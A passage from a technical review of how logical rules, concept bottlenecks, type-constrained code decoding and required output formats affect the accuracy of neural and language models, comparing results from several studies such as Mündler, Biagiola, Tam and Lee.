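Training on several tasks can fix what the concepts mean without any concept labels. If the extractor has to fit AND as well as XOR, the swap no longer fits. In a test with handwritten digits, DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits was 0 when it learned only their sums, 37.6 when it learned only their products, and 99.8 when it learned both. The developer has to choose a second task that breaks the symmetry and collect answers for it. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the training pairs are (4, 5) and (3, 2), and a network trained to give both the sum and whether the first digit is larger can still read (4, 5) as (3, 6) and (3, 2) as (4, 1).

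Another option is reconstruction, which trains the network to rebuild its input from the concepts. This prevents it from merging concepts, because two inputs with the same concepts would look the same when rebuilt. For three-bit parity, reconstruction reduces the 65,536 mappings to 4! × 4! = 576, according to Marconato, Teso and Passerini. The remaining 575 shortcuts only rearrange combinations, without losing information. Adding labels for six of the eight combinations (three for each answer) removes them all. Rebuilding handwritten digits is easy, but rebuilding a street scene takes a much more capable network and may require someone to mark the objects first.

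If the shortcuts can't be removed, the system can at least indicate which concepts are ambiguous. Suppose a network trained on XOR is given a 1 and a 0. The labels support the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, so the network should give each a probability of 1/2. Most extractors can't, because they assign each digit an independent probability. Giving each digit a 1/2 chance of being 1 would also give (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 1/4 each, and those readings lead to the wrong answer. Training therefore favours extractors that put all the probability on one reading, even though it may be the wrong one.

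A method called bears avoids this by training several extractors to give different outputs where the labels allow it, then averaging those outputs. Five to ten extractors were enough in tests, though each one adds to the compute needed for training and use. The shortcuts remain, but a developer learns which concepts to distrust and where a few labels would help most.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

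In Koh and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the network first predicts concepts that people have labelled, and a second part, usually a simple weighted sum, learns to turn them into the answer. A user who sees a wrong concept can correct it and get a new answer.

If a model learns its rule as well as its concepts, and has no concept labels, it can get both wrong and still fit the training answers. The 2026 overview calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. Concept labels help, but they do not ensure that the model learns the right rule.

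Bottleneck models also have a known weakness called leakage, in which the values of labelled concepts carry unlabelled information. This is possible because the values are usually graded. Suppose a shop's model has the concept "has a receipt". Among customers who have one, the network could output 0.91 for regular customers and 0.90 for new ones. Both values count as "yes", and the training penalty for 0.90 is only slightly larger. But if the second part of the model computes 100 × (value − 0.905), it gets +0.5 for regular customers and −0.5 for new ones. The shop would then refuse new customers, while the explanation would show only that both groups had receipts.

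A developer can test for this by training a separate program to predict, from the concept values alone, something they should not reveal, such as whether the customer is new. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 closes this particular channel, but it also discards the network's uncertainty, which can make the answers less accurate.

### A bottleneck in a language model

In February 2026, Guide Labs released an 8-billion-parameter language model with a layer of named concepts. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its context, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. Sparse and program-like transformers restrict a network's internals, whereas a concept bottleneck leaves the layers that compute the concept values opaque.

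The concept layer seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Those models differ in other ways too, so isolating the layer's effect would require training an otherwise identical model on the same data without it. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found that capability and interpretability both improve as training compute grows. That is encouraging, but the layer could still reduce accuracy by the same amount at every size.

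It is less clear how much of the output depends on named concepts. In the formula Guide Labs published with the software, the vector that determines the next token is a sum of three terms: the known concepts, an "unknown" part that captures what they miss, and a small correction. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, though, says that the bottleneck "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

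Known concepts can supply most of a token's score without deciding which token the model outputs. Suppose they contribute 5.0 to the score of the token "approve" and 4.9 to "refuse", while the unknown part contributes 0.2 and 0.6. "Refuse" wins by 5.5 to 5.2. The known concepts supply 89% of its score, but on their own they would give "approve" the higher score. Measuring how often the model's output changes without the unknown part would be more useful than measuring the known concepts' share.

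Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the model was never explicitly trained to learn, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters. After training, people have to work out what these concepts mean, as they would with an ordinary network.

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. Guide Labs says that users can suppress or amplify individual concepts while the model is running. If the text changes as expected, the concept does have an effect, which answers the objection for that concept. This test would not rule out leakage, because a concept can affect the text as expected and still carry information that its name does not mention.

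## Experiments with type constraints on generated code

Reasoning shortcuts arise because a network has to learn what the terms in a rule mean. The rules of a programming language avoid this problem because its designers define every type and a compiler can check any finished program against the rules. Code is therefore a good place to test whether stricter formal rules improve what a model does as well as the form of its output.

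In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) studied compilation errors in programs that models wrote in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Only 6% were syntax errors, so enforcing a grammar alone would prevent few of them. The other 94% were failed type checks, so the researchers built a constrainer that enforces types during generation.

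### How a type constrainer works

In one example, the variable `num` holds a number and CodeLlama 34B has just generated `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` accepts only strings, so the model's continuation, `, 10)`, is grammatical but does not compile. The continuation `.toString()` would compile, because it turns the number into a string first.

The constrainer uses a prefix automaton, which reads the program one character at a time. Its states record which part of the program is being written, which variables exist, what types they have and what type the current position requires. Mündler and colleagues built it so that every state it can reach leads to at least one complete, well-typed program. The constrainer rejects any token that would leave the automaton with no state to move to.

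The hard part is deciding whether an unfinished expression can still end up with the required type. The constrainer searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the arrows are operations. For example, the arrow for `.toString` leads from "number" to "function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string". So `num` may appear where a string is required, as long as a suitable operation follows. The graph is infinite because functions can return functions that return functions, so the search skips very complicated types. It can therefore miss routes that exist, but it never reports a false one, so the constrainer is sound but incomplete.

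Missing features are a larger source of incompleteness. Microsoft's TypeScript compiler has more than 427,000 lines of code, while this constrainer has about 11,000. The constrainer does not support user-defined classes, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the program. It also requires type annotations in some places where TypeScript makes them optional.

At each step, the program draws a token, checks it, and draws again only if the check fails. This gives the same probabilities as masking the whole vocabulary. With the smallest model, the first token drawn passed in 99.4% of cases. When Mündler and colleagues tried checking every token in the vocabulary, no task finished within five minutes.

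### Fewer compilation errors

The experiments used six open-weight models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, and two collections of short programming tasks with test cases, HumanEval and MBPP. The models had to write functions from descriptions, translate them from Python, and repair programs that had failed to compile.

When the models wrote functions from descriptions, type constraints cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Enforcing syntax perfectly would have cut that number by only 9.0% and 4.8%. Functional correctness, the share of programs that pass their tests, improved much less. The average relative gain was 3.5% for writing, 5.0% for translation and 37.0% for repair, where the models had started from low scores.

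Some of the corrections were obviously helpful. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function that looped through possible divisors of a number and returned the largest, but returned nothing if the loop found none. The constrainer prevented the function from ending until every path through it returned a number, so the model added a final line that returned 1.

Other corrections did not lead to a working program. When the constrainer stopped CodeLlama from sorting a single number, the model converted the number to text, then kept splitting, reversing and joining the text until it ran out of tokens. The guarantee covers only programs that the model finishes, and unfinished programs accounted for a considerable part of the remaining compilation errors.

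### What happened when every program was constrained

Biagiola and colleagues ran the same constrainer on the same six models and got the opposite result. They used three settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and repeated every run ten times. All six models attempted HumanEval, and the weakest and strongest also attempted MBPP. In total, the models wrote about 104,000 programs.

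Functional correctness was higher without constraints in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22 of them. Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval at temperature 0.1 without constraints and 72.3% with them.

The constraints did not reliably help programs compile. The share that compiled rose from 85.5% to 92.0% for CodeLlama at temperature 1, but fell from 98.1% to 90.9% for Qwen2.5-32B at temperature 0.1. Part of Qwen's drop came from unfinished programs, since 3.5% of its constrained programs hit the token or time limit and almost none of its unconstrained ones did. The constrainer also crashed on some tasks. Among the Qwen programs that did compile, about 80% of the constrained ones passed their tests, compared with 84% of the unconstrained ones.

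One HumanEval task, for example, asks for a function that counts the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote a loop that called a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and then defined the helper below it. TypeScript allows this, and the program was correct.

The constrainer accepts a call only to a function that already exists at that point. It allows the letters `is` because TypeScript has a built-in function, `isNaN`, which checks whether a value is "not a number", but it blocks the `P` that follows. The natural way to finish the name is then `isNaN`, so the model calls that instead and later defines an unused helper, `isN`. The program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other runs, the same substitution sent the model into a loop that lasted until the limit.

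Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B had written for HumanEval without constraints. The constrainer rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

They also measured the probability the model assigned to each finished program. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs were significantly less probable than unconstrained ones on 22% of tasks, and more probable on only 2%. There was almost no difference on tasks that Gemma 2 2B solved both with and without constraints. This fits the explanation that the harm comes from forcing the model away from valid code it would otherwise have written.

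### The cost of one forbidden space

If incompleteness is the cause, a complete constrainer should do no harm. TypeScript is too complicated to test this, so Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A typical line is `port = 8080`. They wrote a grammar that accepts every valid TOML document, then made four incomplete versions by forbidding one feature at a time. Three models each produced 100 documents ten times, and the table gives the percentage that exactly matched the reference answer.

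| Rule | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Comments forbidden | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Dotted keys forbidden | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| Space before `=` forbidden | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar greatly helped the smallest model, because about 40% of its unconstrained documents were invalid. It did not help the largest model, which, apart from timeouts, made syntax errors in only 0.2% of cases.

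Forbidding the space before the equals sign removes no content, since `port=8080` means the same as `port = 8080`, yet it cut the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. Strict matching does not explain the drop, because only 2.9% of the documents were valid TOML. Under this restriction, 86.5% of runs reached the 60-second limit, compared with 8.3% under the complete grammar. A longer limit might have let some of them finish. Forbidding every optional space lowered this model's score less than forbidding only this one, and the experiment does not explain why. Forbidding comments, which sounds more drastic, made no difference. A restriction that seems trivial to a person can evidently be serious for a model, and it is hard to guess in advance which ones will be.

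The table also suggests that constraints offer less benefit relative to their risk as models improve. A strong model makes few errors of form that a constraint could prevent, but a slightly wrong rule can still eliminate almost all of its performance.

Weak models have more to gain from constraints. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) tested constraints on code that calls web services, and they increased correctness for every model on its synthetic tasks. When models had to write the whole call, average correctness rose by 209%, but only to 28%. Without constraints, some of the models had produced no code that would run. The paper recommends always using constrained decoding for such calls. This is reasonable for models this weak, but it goes too far for stronger models or for constraints that exclude valid calls.

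Even the complete TOML grammar does not guarantee a valid document. TOML forbids defining the same key twice in one place, and this grammar cannot enforce that rule. Without constraints, Qwen2.5-32B produced 102 invalid documents in 1,000, of which 66 had conflicting keys. With the grammar, 66 were still invalid.

### Training the model to fit the constrainer

Changing the model can also reduce the mismatch. Biagiola and colleagues trained each model on the tasks for which the constrainer had rejected more than 90% of that model's unconstrained programs. The reward was 1 if the constrainer accepted a program and 0 if it did not. After training, the constrainer accepted 92% of the models' unconstrained HumanEval programs, up from 72%.

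| Model and benchmark | Constrained, before and after | Unconstrained, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0 → 32.1 | 35.7 → 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9 → 46.6 | 50.4 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 72.3 → 77.6 | 82.3 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 70.1 → 76.3 | 79.5 → 80.1 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B regained more than half of the performance it had lost under the constraints. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the gap between constrained and unconstrained performance closed almost entirely because the model became worse without constraints. The reward did not depend on whether a program worked, so well-typed code could earn it even when the code was wrong. Fine-tuning may also look more effective than it would on new problems, since the final scores include the tasks used for training.

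Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TyFlow*, go further and change what the model generates. They argue that a constraint can remove ill-typed programs but cannot help a model choose among the well-typed ones. Their model chooses typing rules one at a time instead of writing a program as text, and a separate program turns these choices into code. Every resulting program is well-typed under the type system they implemented, and more of the programs passed their tests than with ordinary generation.

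### Why the two studies disagree

Mündler et al. and Biagiola et al. both used limits of 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds, and both measured the share of programs that passed their tests. The important difference is what they counted as a constrained result.

Mündler and colleagues first let the model write each program without constraints. If it compiled, they kept it. Only if it failed did they generate another program with constraints. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraints to every program. Both studies tested HumanEval at temperature 1, so their scores can be set side by side:

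| Model | Unconstrained (Mündler) | Constrained after a failure (Mündler) | Unconstrained (Biagiola) | Always constrained (Biagiola) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |

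Without constraints, the two studies' scores differ by at most 2.6 points for every model. With constraints, the scores are always above the baseline in one study and always below it in the other.

Mündler and colleagues' procedure cannot lower a score, because it replaces only programs that do not compile, and those would fail their tests anyway. They chose it to estimate what a constrainer for all of TypeScript would achieve. The reasoning is good for programs that compile, because a complete constrainer would have found no token to reject in them and would have left them unchanged.

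The estimate is less certain for programs that fail to compile, because the model gets a second attempt as well as the constraints, and some of the gain may come from the second attempt. Mündler and colleagues did not report how often a second attempt without constraints would have worked. In their repair test, Qwen2.5-32B received a broken HumanEval program with the compiler's error message and produced a correct program 65.4% of the time without constraints.

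The two results are compatible. An incomplete type constrainer helps as a fallback for programs that have already failed, but does harm when it is also applied to programs that would have been fine without it. The finding that type constraints improve functional correctness therefore doesn't justify applying them to every program, as the last column shows.

### A language designed for its constrainer

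Designers can also avoid incompleteness by changing the target language. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) did this at Netflix in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, for a video game in which a model writes new abilities for the player's character during play. No programmer is there to fix a crash, so the code has to run the first time.

Li and colleagues created sLua, a restricted version of the scripting language Lua. Every declaration of a local variable states its type before its value, so the constrainer rarely has to consider many possibilities at once. The constrainer uses small grammars that it fills in as the program grows. Where text has to come next, for example, the grammar lists the available variables and functions that can produce it. They say the decoder can still generate every valid sLua program, which makes it complete as well as sound.

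Well-typed programs can still crash or run forever, and no algorithm can decide for every program in an ordinary language whether it will stop. Li and colleagues therefore removed the features that cause such failures. The language has no recursive functions, no null pointers and no data structures that grow. It also limits how many times a loop can run and how deeply one effect in the game can trigger others. They proved that, with these restrictions, every script the decoder finishes will terminate and run in the game engine without errors. The proof assumes the particular set of 55 functions through which scripts act on the game. It does not show that scripts do what they are meant to do, for example that an ability called "poison" poisons its target.

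Each method had to create sets of four abilities with up to four supporting effects, ten times for each of eight themes. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder with constraints succeeded more often than the same model without them, and more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time. The constrained model failed only when it ran past 1,500 tokens without finishing. Claude graded all the scripts. When the models could correct their errors, Claude's sets scored 90 or more in 38 of 80 attempts and the constrained model's in 33, though a model may favour its own work when grading. Constraints slowed generation from 18.9 tokens per second to 7.6.

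So a guarantee can cover how a program runs as well as how it is written, if the designers are willing to give up much of the language. This restriction matters little for short game scripts, but it would matter far more for general software, which relies on the features that sLua leaves out.

### Blocking valid programs or letting invalid ones through

Where the language cannot change, designers have to choose which mistakes their constrainer will make. Biagiola and colleagues would put soundness first, because it guarantees that every finished program is valid. Cesario (2026), in *Language Models Need Some Space*, also wants to exclude all invalid programs, and proposes reducing the resulting harm by preparing the training data, the language or the model's architecture so that there are fewer ways to write the same thing.

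In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) present a tool that checks unfinished programs in Rust, a language whose strict memory rules make valid code hard to write. The tool finishes the program with placeholder code and passes it to the ordinary Rust compiler. For a small language modelled on Rust, they proved that the tool never rejects a program that could still be completed, and checked the proof in Lean. The tool can accept some programs that cannot be completed, so the finished program still has to go through the compiler.

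When the compiler finds an error, the model receives the error message and can rewrite code it has already generated. A token-by-token constrainer can only restrict what comes next. In one example, a model has written a line that makes a later use of the variable `tag` illegal. A constrainer that detects the problem only when `tag` appears again can block the next character, but the fix has to be made two lines earlier. Across seven models and two kinds of Rust task, checking during generation produced fewer compilation errors and better functional correctness in most cases than checking only at the end. The method also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are not available.

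Returning to an earlier choice can help even when the constrainer correctly rejects a token. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to compute the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch. The model gave a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Masking allows `matrix_` because other valid names begin with it, but then blocks `rank`, so the model produces `matrix_power` 58% of the time. *AdapTrack* returns to the earlier choice when most of the probability after it falls on invalid continuations. Combined with a type constrainer, it improved on plain constrained decoding by up to 7.84% on HumanEval and 6.42% on MBPP. It does not add missing features to a constrainer, so a call to `isPalindrome` before its definition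 would still be forbidden.

If a compiler can check the finished program and the model can try again, letting some invalid code through seems better than blocking some valid code. An invalid program then only means one more attempt, but if the constrainer turns a valid program into a different one, the change may go unnoticed. Soundness matters more where there is no time for another attempt, as in the game.

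The same applies to specifications outside programming. The toy refund grammar stops at two digits, so it rejects the $100 refund that the shop permits. Suppose a customer is owed that amount and the model generates it one digit at a time. After `10`, the grammar blocks the second zero and permits only the closing bracket. The resulting command is valid, so the shop refunds $10 and no error appears. Without the grammar, the command would have been right. If the shop had used the grammar only to check finished commands, the check would have rejected the $100 command, and someone could have found the mistake in the rule.

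Engineers can look for such gaps before deploying a constrainer by running it on outputs they already know are valid, as Biagiola and colleagues did with their 4,231 programs, and counting how many it rejects.

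## Experiments with required formats and reasoning accuracy

A constrainer that accepts every valid answer can still reduce accuracy if the format makes the model answer before working through the problem. Language models solve hard problems better when they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. If a shop forces every reply to begin with `refund(#`, the model has to give an order number and an amount without first writing out the purchase date or the policy's conditions.

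### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the current argument about how much required formats reduce accuracy with *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They gave five models three reasoning tasks: solving school maths problems from the GSM8K collection, joining the last letters of the words in a list, and tracking objects that people swap. The models answered either in plain text or in a format such as JSON, with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over nine wordings of the prompt.

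| Model | Maths, text → JSON | Last letters, text → JSON | Swapped objects, text → JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 74.7 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 28.0 | 27.0 → 15.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 → 49.3 | 56.7 → 25.2 | 20.4 → 20.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 → 23.4 | 57.7 → 56.7 | 36.6 → 49.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 → 84.2 | 56.8 → 39.0 | 49.4 → 50.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 → 89.2 | 65.4 → 77.0 | 58.2 → 65.1 |

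The results in Tam and colleagues' table are more mixed than their conclusion that required formats significantly reduce reasoning ability. The largest drop, for Claude 3 Haiku in maths, is at least partly due to formatting errors, since 60% of those JSON answers did not parse.

The figures in the table come from tests that used instructions in the prompt, without constrained decoding. The researchers also tried "JSON mode", a setting meant to ensure that the output is valid JSON. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 1.8% of the last-letter problems right. Every response gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. On classification tasks, formats often improved accuracy. When choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini was right 41.6% of the time in plain text and 84.9% in JSON mode.

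In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation. Kurt found that one of the JSON-mode prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving the fields. With better prompts, LLaMA 3 8B did slightly better with constraints than without them: 78% against 77% in maths, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on swapped objects. These gains are small (four points on the 150 last-letter problems is six problems), but they are evidence against a large, unavoidable loss. Kurt's last-letter format also included up to 250 characters of reasoning before the answer.

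### What a strict grammar rules out

A format that leaves no room for reasoning provably limits the problems a transformer can solve. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer restricted to a grammar that accepts only finitely many strings, such as "yes" and "no", can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve.

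Deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Under a grammar that allows only a yes or no answer, no transformer can solve it correctly for street maps of every size unless TC⁰ equals a larger class called NL, which few complexity theorists believe. This result holds for any weights, so better training would not help. A suitable transformer can carry out the search step by step if it is allowed enough intermediate tokens.

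The remedy is to change the grammar to allow reasoning before the answer. Banerjee and colleagues proved that this restores the lost reasoning power and that the final answer still always fits the original grammar. Their decoder, CRANE, lets the model write freely and applies the constraint only between the markers `<<` and `>>`.

In one example from the CRANE paper, a customer hires a vehicle, gets some hours free, and pays a set price for the first paid hour and a multiple of that price for each later hour. The model has to write a formula for the total. For five hours with one free, a first-hour price of $20 and a multiplier of 2, the correct total is 20 + 3 × 40 = $140. Under ordinary constraints, the model wrote a syntactically valid formula that gives $220. When it reasoned without constraints, its formula had a syntax error. With CRANE, it wrote the correct formula. On two benchmarks,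 one of formulas like this and one of logic problems, CRANE was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives.

The theorem does not apply to a JSON format with a free-text field before the answer, because that field leaves room for the intermediate steps. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 hard competition maths problems. The model scored 56.3% in free text, but only 17.0% when the prompt asked for JSON with only an answer. Adding a single reasoning field to the JSON raised the score to 58.7%.

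Tool calls are especially prone to this problem. Fan required the smaller GPT-4o-mini to submit its answers as function calls, as an order system might require for refunds. The model then wrote only the call's arguments and scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text.

### Costs from the prompt and costs from the decoder

Some models lose accuracy even when the format has a reasoning field. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated two possible causes by running the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. It tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in four formats.

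Most of the accuracy loss appeared when the prompt only requested the format. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without masking and three showed it only with masking. Across the experiments, average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

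This limits what better decoding can achieve, because methods such as grammar-aligned decoding correct only the distortion from masking, not the effect of the prompt. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their findings to code or function calls, where an answer must follow the rules to be correct.

Masking itself sometimes causes large losses in accuracy. The maths accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced an XML grammar. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which the grammar accepts. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for JSON and that this training did not carry over to other formats.

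*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared 11 models and found that the effect of constraints depends on a model's training. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, often improved under constraints. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, often did worse at generating text but about as well at classification. The log probabilities suggest that constraints push these models away from the natural language they would otherwise produce and into formats to which they assign lower probability. Examples in the prompt helped the constrained models more than the unconstrained ones.

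The smallest models can do very badly when a format is required. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) ran three models of under 3 billion parameters on simple synthetic tasks, producing 15,000 outputs. Compared with a prompt that only requested JSON, a strict answer-only schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers given without the schema were in JSON that software could not use. But the share that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and a program that reads the output cannot detect these errors.

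Ray also had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid with or without constraints, yet the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting length. In one case the user asked for 30 minutes and the model entered 180.

The schema itself cannot explain this drop, because a complete constrainer barely changes the outputs of a model that almost never breaks the format. The tool may have blocked something the schema permits, such as a different order of fields, just as the TOML grammars forbade a harmless space. The validity check may also have been more lenient than the constrainer, or the two runs may have differed in some other way.

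### Drafting first

If models lose accuracy because they reason and format at the same time, a system can have them reason first and format afterwards. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, letting the model answer freely and then asking it to reformat the answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Turning on the model's built-in thinking, a scratchpad that it fills before the visible answer, improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11.

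In *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) have the model write a draft without constraints, then apply constraints in a second step with the draft in context. They measure how strongly a mask interferes by summing log(1/α) over all decoding steps, where α is the model's total probability for the allowed tokens. If a model is about to write "The answer is 14" and gives an opening brace a probability of 0.01, forcing the brace adds about 4.6. After a draft that contains the answer, the model is more likely to produce the brace unforced, so α is close to 1 and the step adds almost nothing.

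They counted an answer as correct only if it was also in the required format. The table shows their results on GSM8K.

| Model size (parameters) | Format requested in prompt | Constrained decoding | Draft, then constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.5 | 15.2 | 39.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.3 | 49.4 | 73.9 |
| 3 billion | 59.1 | 73.2 | 84.5 |
| 8 billion | 76.8 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
| 14 billion | 91.1 | 86.4 | 95.2 |

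The JSON format in the constrained runs already had a list of steps before the answer, so space to reason inside the format helped these models less than a free draft did. Drafting uses more compute, but that doesn't seem to explain the gain. Averaged over six models, a single draft gave 78% accuracy, while a majority vote over 13 constrained answers gave 73%.

These results don't show why drafting works. Reddy and colleagues attribute the losses to masking, whereas Lee and colleagues attribute most of them to the prompt. A draft should help in either case, because it lets the model reason in its own words and makes the required tokens more likely.

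A second pass may not be needed to put the answer in the required format. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, such as an opening brace, and then constrain the rest. This adds only 10 to 20 tokens, and they report gains of up to 27% over unconstrained generation. They also compared it with the two-step method of Tam and colleagues, in which a second model extracts the answer. With LLaMA 3 8B, the trigger method scored 77.9% against 74.7% for the two-step method in maths and 39.0% against 27.0% on swapped objects, but 69.1% against 70.1% on last letters. Some of the gains reflect better extraction of answers rather than better reasoning. If the trigger is a brace, a brace in the middle of the reasoning would also end the reasoning early.

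### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and the losses are usually smaller for stronger models. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o closely matched prompts in three formats on eight tasks and found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, two combinations showed an effect, a loss of 2.7 points and a gain of 3.7, which is about what chance would produce. However, a test can miss a real effect, and GPT-4o was already near 100% on several of the tasks.

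Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. Fan used harder maths and a much longer schema, with fields for known values, approach and verification, and Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of this drop occurred because 49% of its answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. It scored 84.0% when the limit was four times as high. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 34.3% even though it never hit the limit.

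Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's capacity, and that stronger models have capacity to spare. The results for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 fit this, at 88.7% in the long format and 89.3% in free text. But when Fan later repeated one of the experiments, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% with the long schema, down from 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. Even if that is right, users of the long schema would have got less accurate answers, and the drop weakens the claim that formatting doesn't harm strong models' reasoning.

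The strongest model in these studies, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, solved 128 of 133 problems from a US mathematics competition in free text and 121 in the long JSON format. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). With extended thinking, it solved 126 in JSON. Fan requested the format in the prompt, so this does not test how strict masking would affect such a model. All these results date from June 2026 or earlier, and they do not show whether formats still reduce the accuracy of the strongest models of late 2026 on problems near the limit of their ability.

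### Schemas that the tools cannot enforce

A constrainer guarantees the format only for schemas it supports. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) observed in *JSONSchemaBench* that constrained decoding had become the dominant way to enforce formats, although few people had evaluated it systematically. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025) tested it on 9,558 JSON schemas from real use and found that some popular tools covered only about half of them. The alternative let the model write freely, checked the result with a validator and returned any errors to the model for another try. It covered 95% of the schemas and typically added one to three seconds for each.

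The gap exists partly because these tools rely on context-free grammars, which cannot express every rule in a schema. For example, such a grammar cannot in general require all items in a list to be different, just as the TOML grammar could not forbid duplicate keys. The tools also had trouble with tokens that straddle grammar symbols and with schemas that need too many parser states.

Checking outputs afterwards can guarantee valid form as well as a sound constrainer does, provided the system releases only outputs that pass a correct validator. But the system may then have nothing to release, as happened with the 5% of schemas that had no valid result. Constrained decoding can also fail to produce a complete output, because it can run out of tokens. JSON may also be an unusually favourable case for checking and retrying, because models have seen so much of it in training.

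### The reasoning that no rule covers

Together, the experiments suggest that much of the accuracy lost to required formats is avoidable if the model reasons before producing the formatted answer. The format guarantee then covers only the final answer, and no grammar restricts the reasoning that determines whether that answer is right.

An example from Nguyen and colleagues shows that the final constraint checks neither the model's reasoning nor whether its answer is correct. Five dancers swap partners, and the model has to say who is dancing with Bob at the end. In its second step, the model assigns Eve a partner who is still dancing with Dave, and by the last step it has both Bob and Claire dancing with Helga. Its answer, Helga, happens to be right. The constrainer then makes the model choose one of five permitted letters, and it chooses A, the letter for Helga, though the format would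 have accepted any of the other four.

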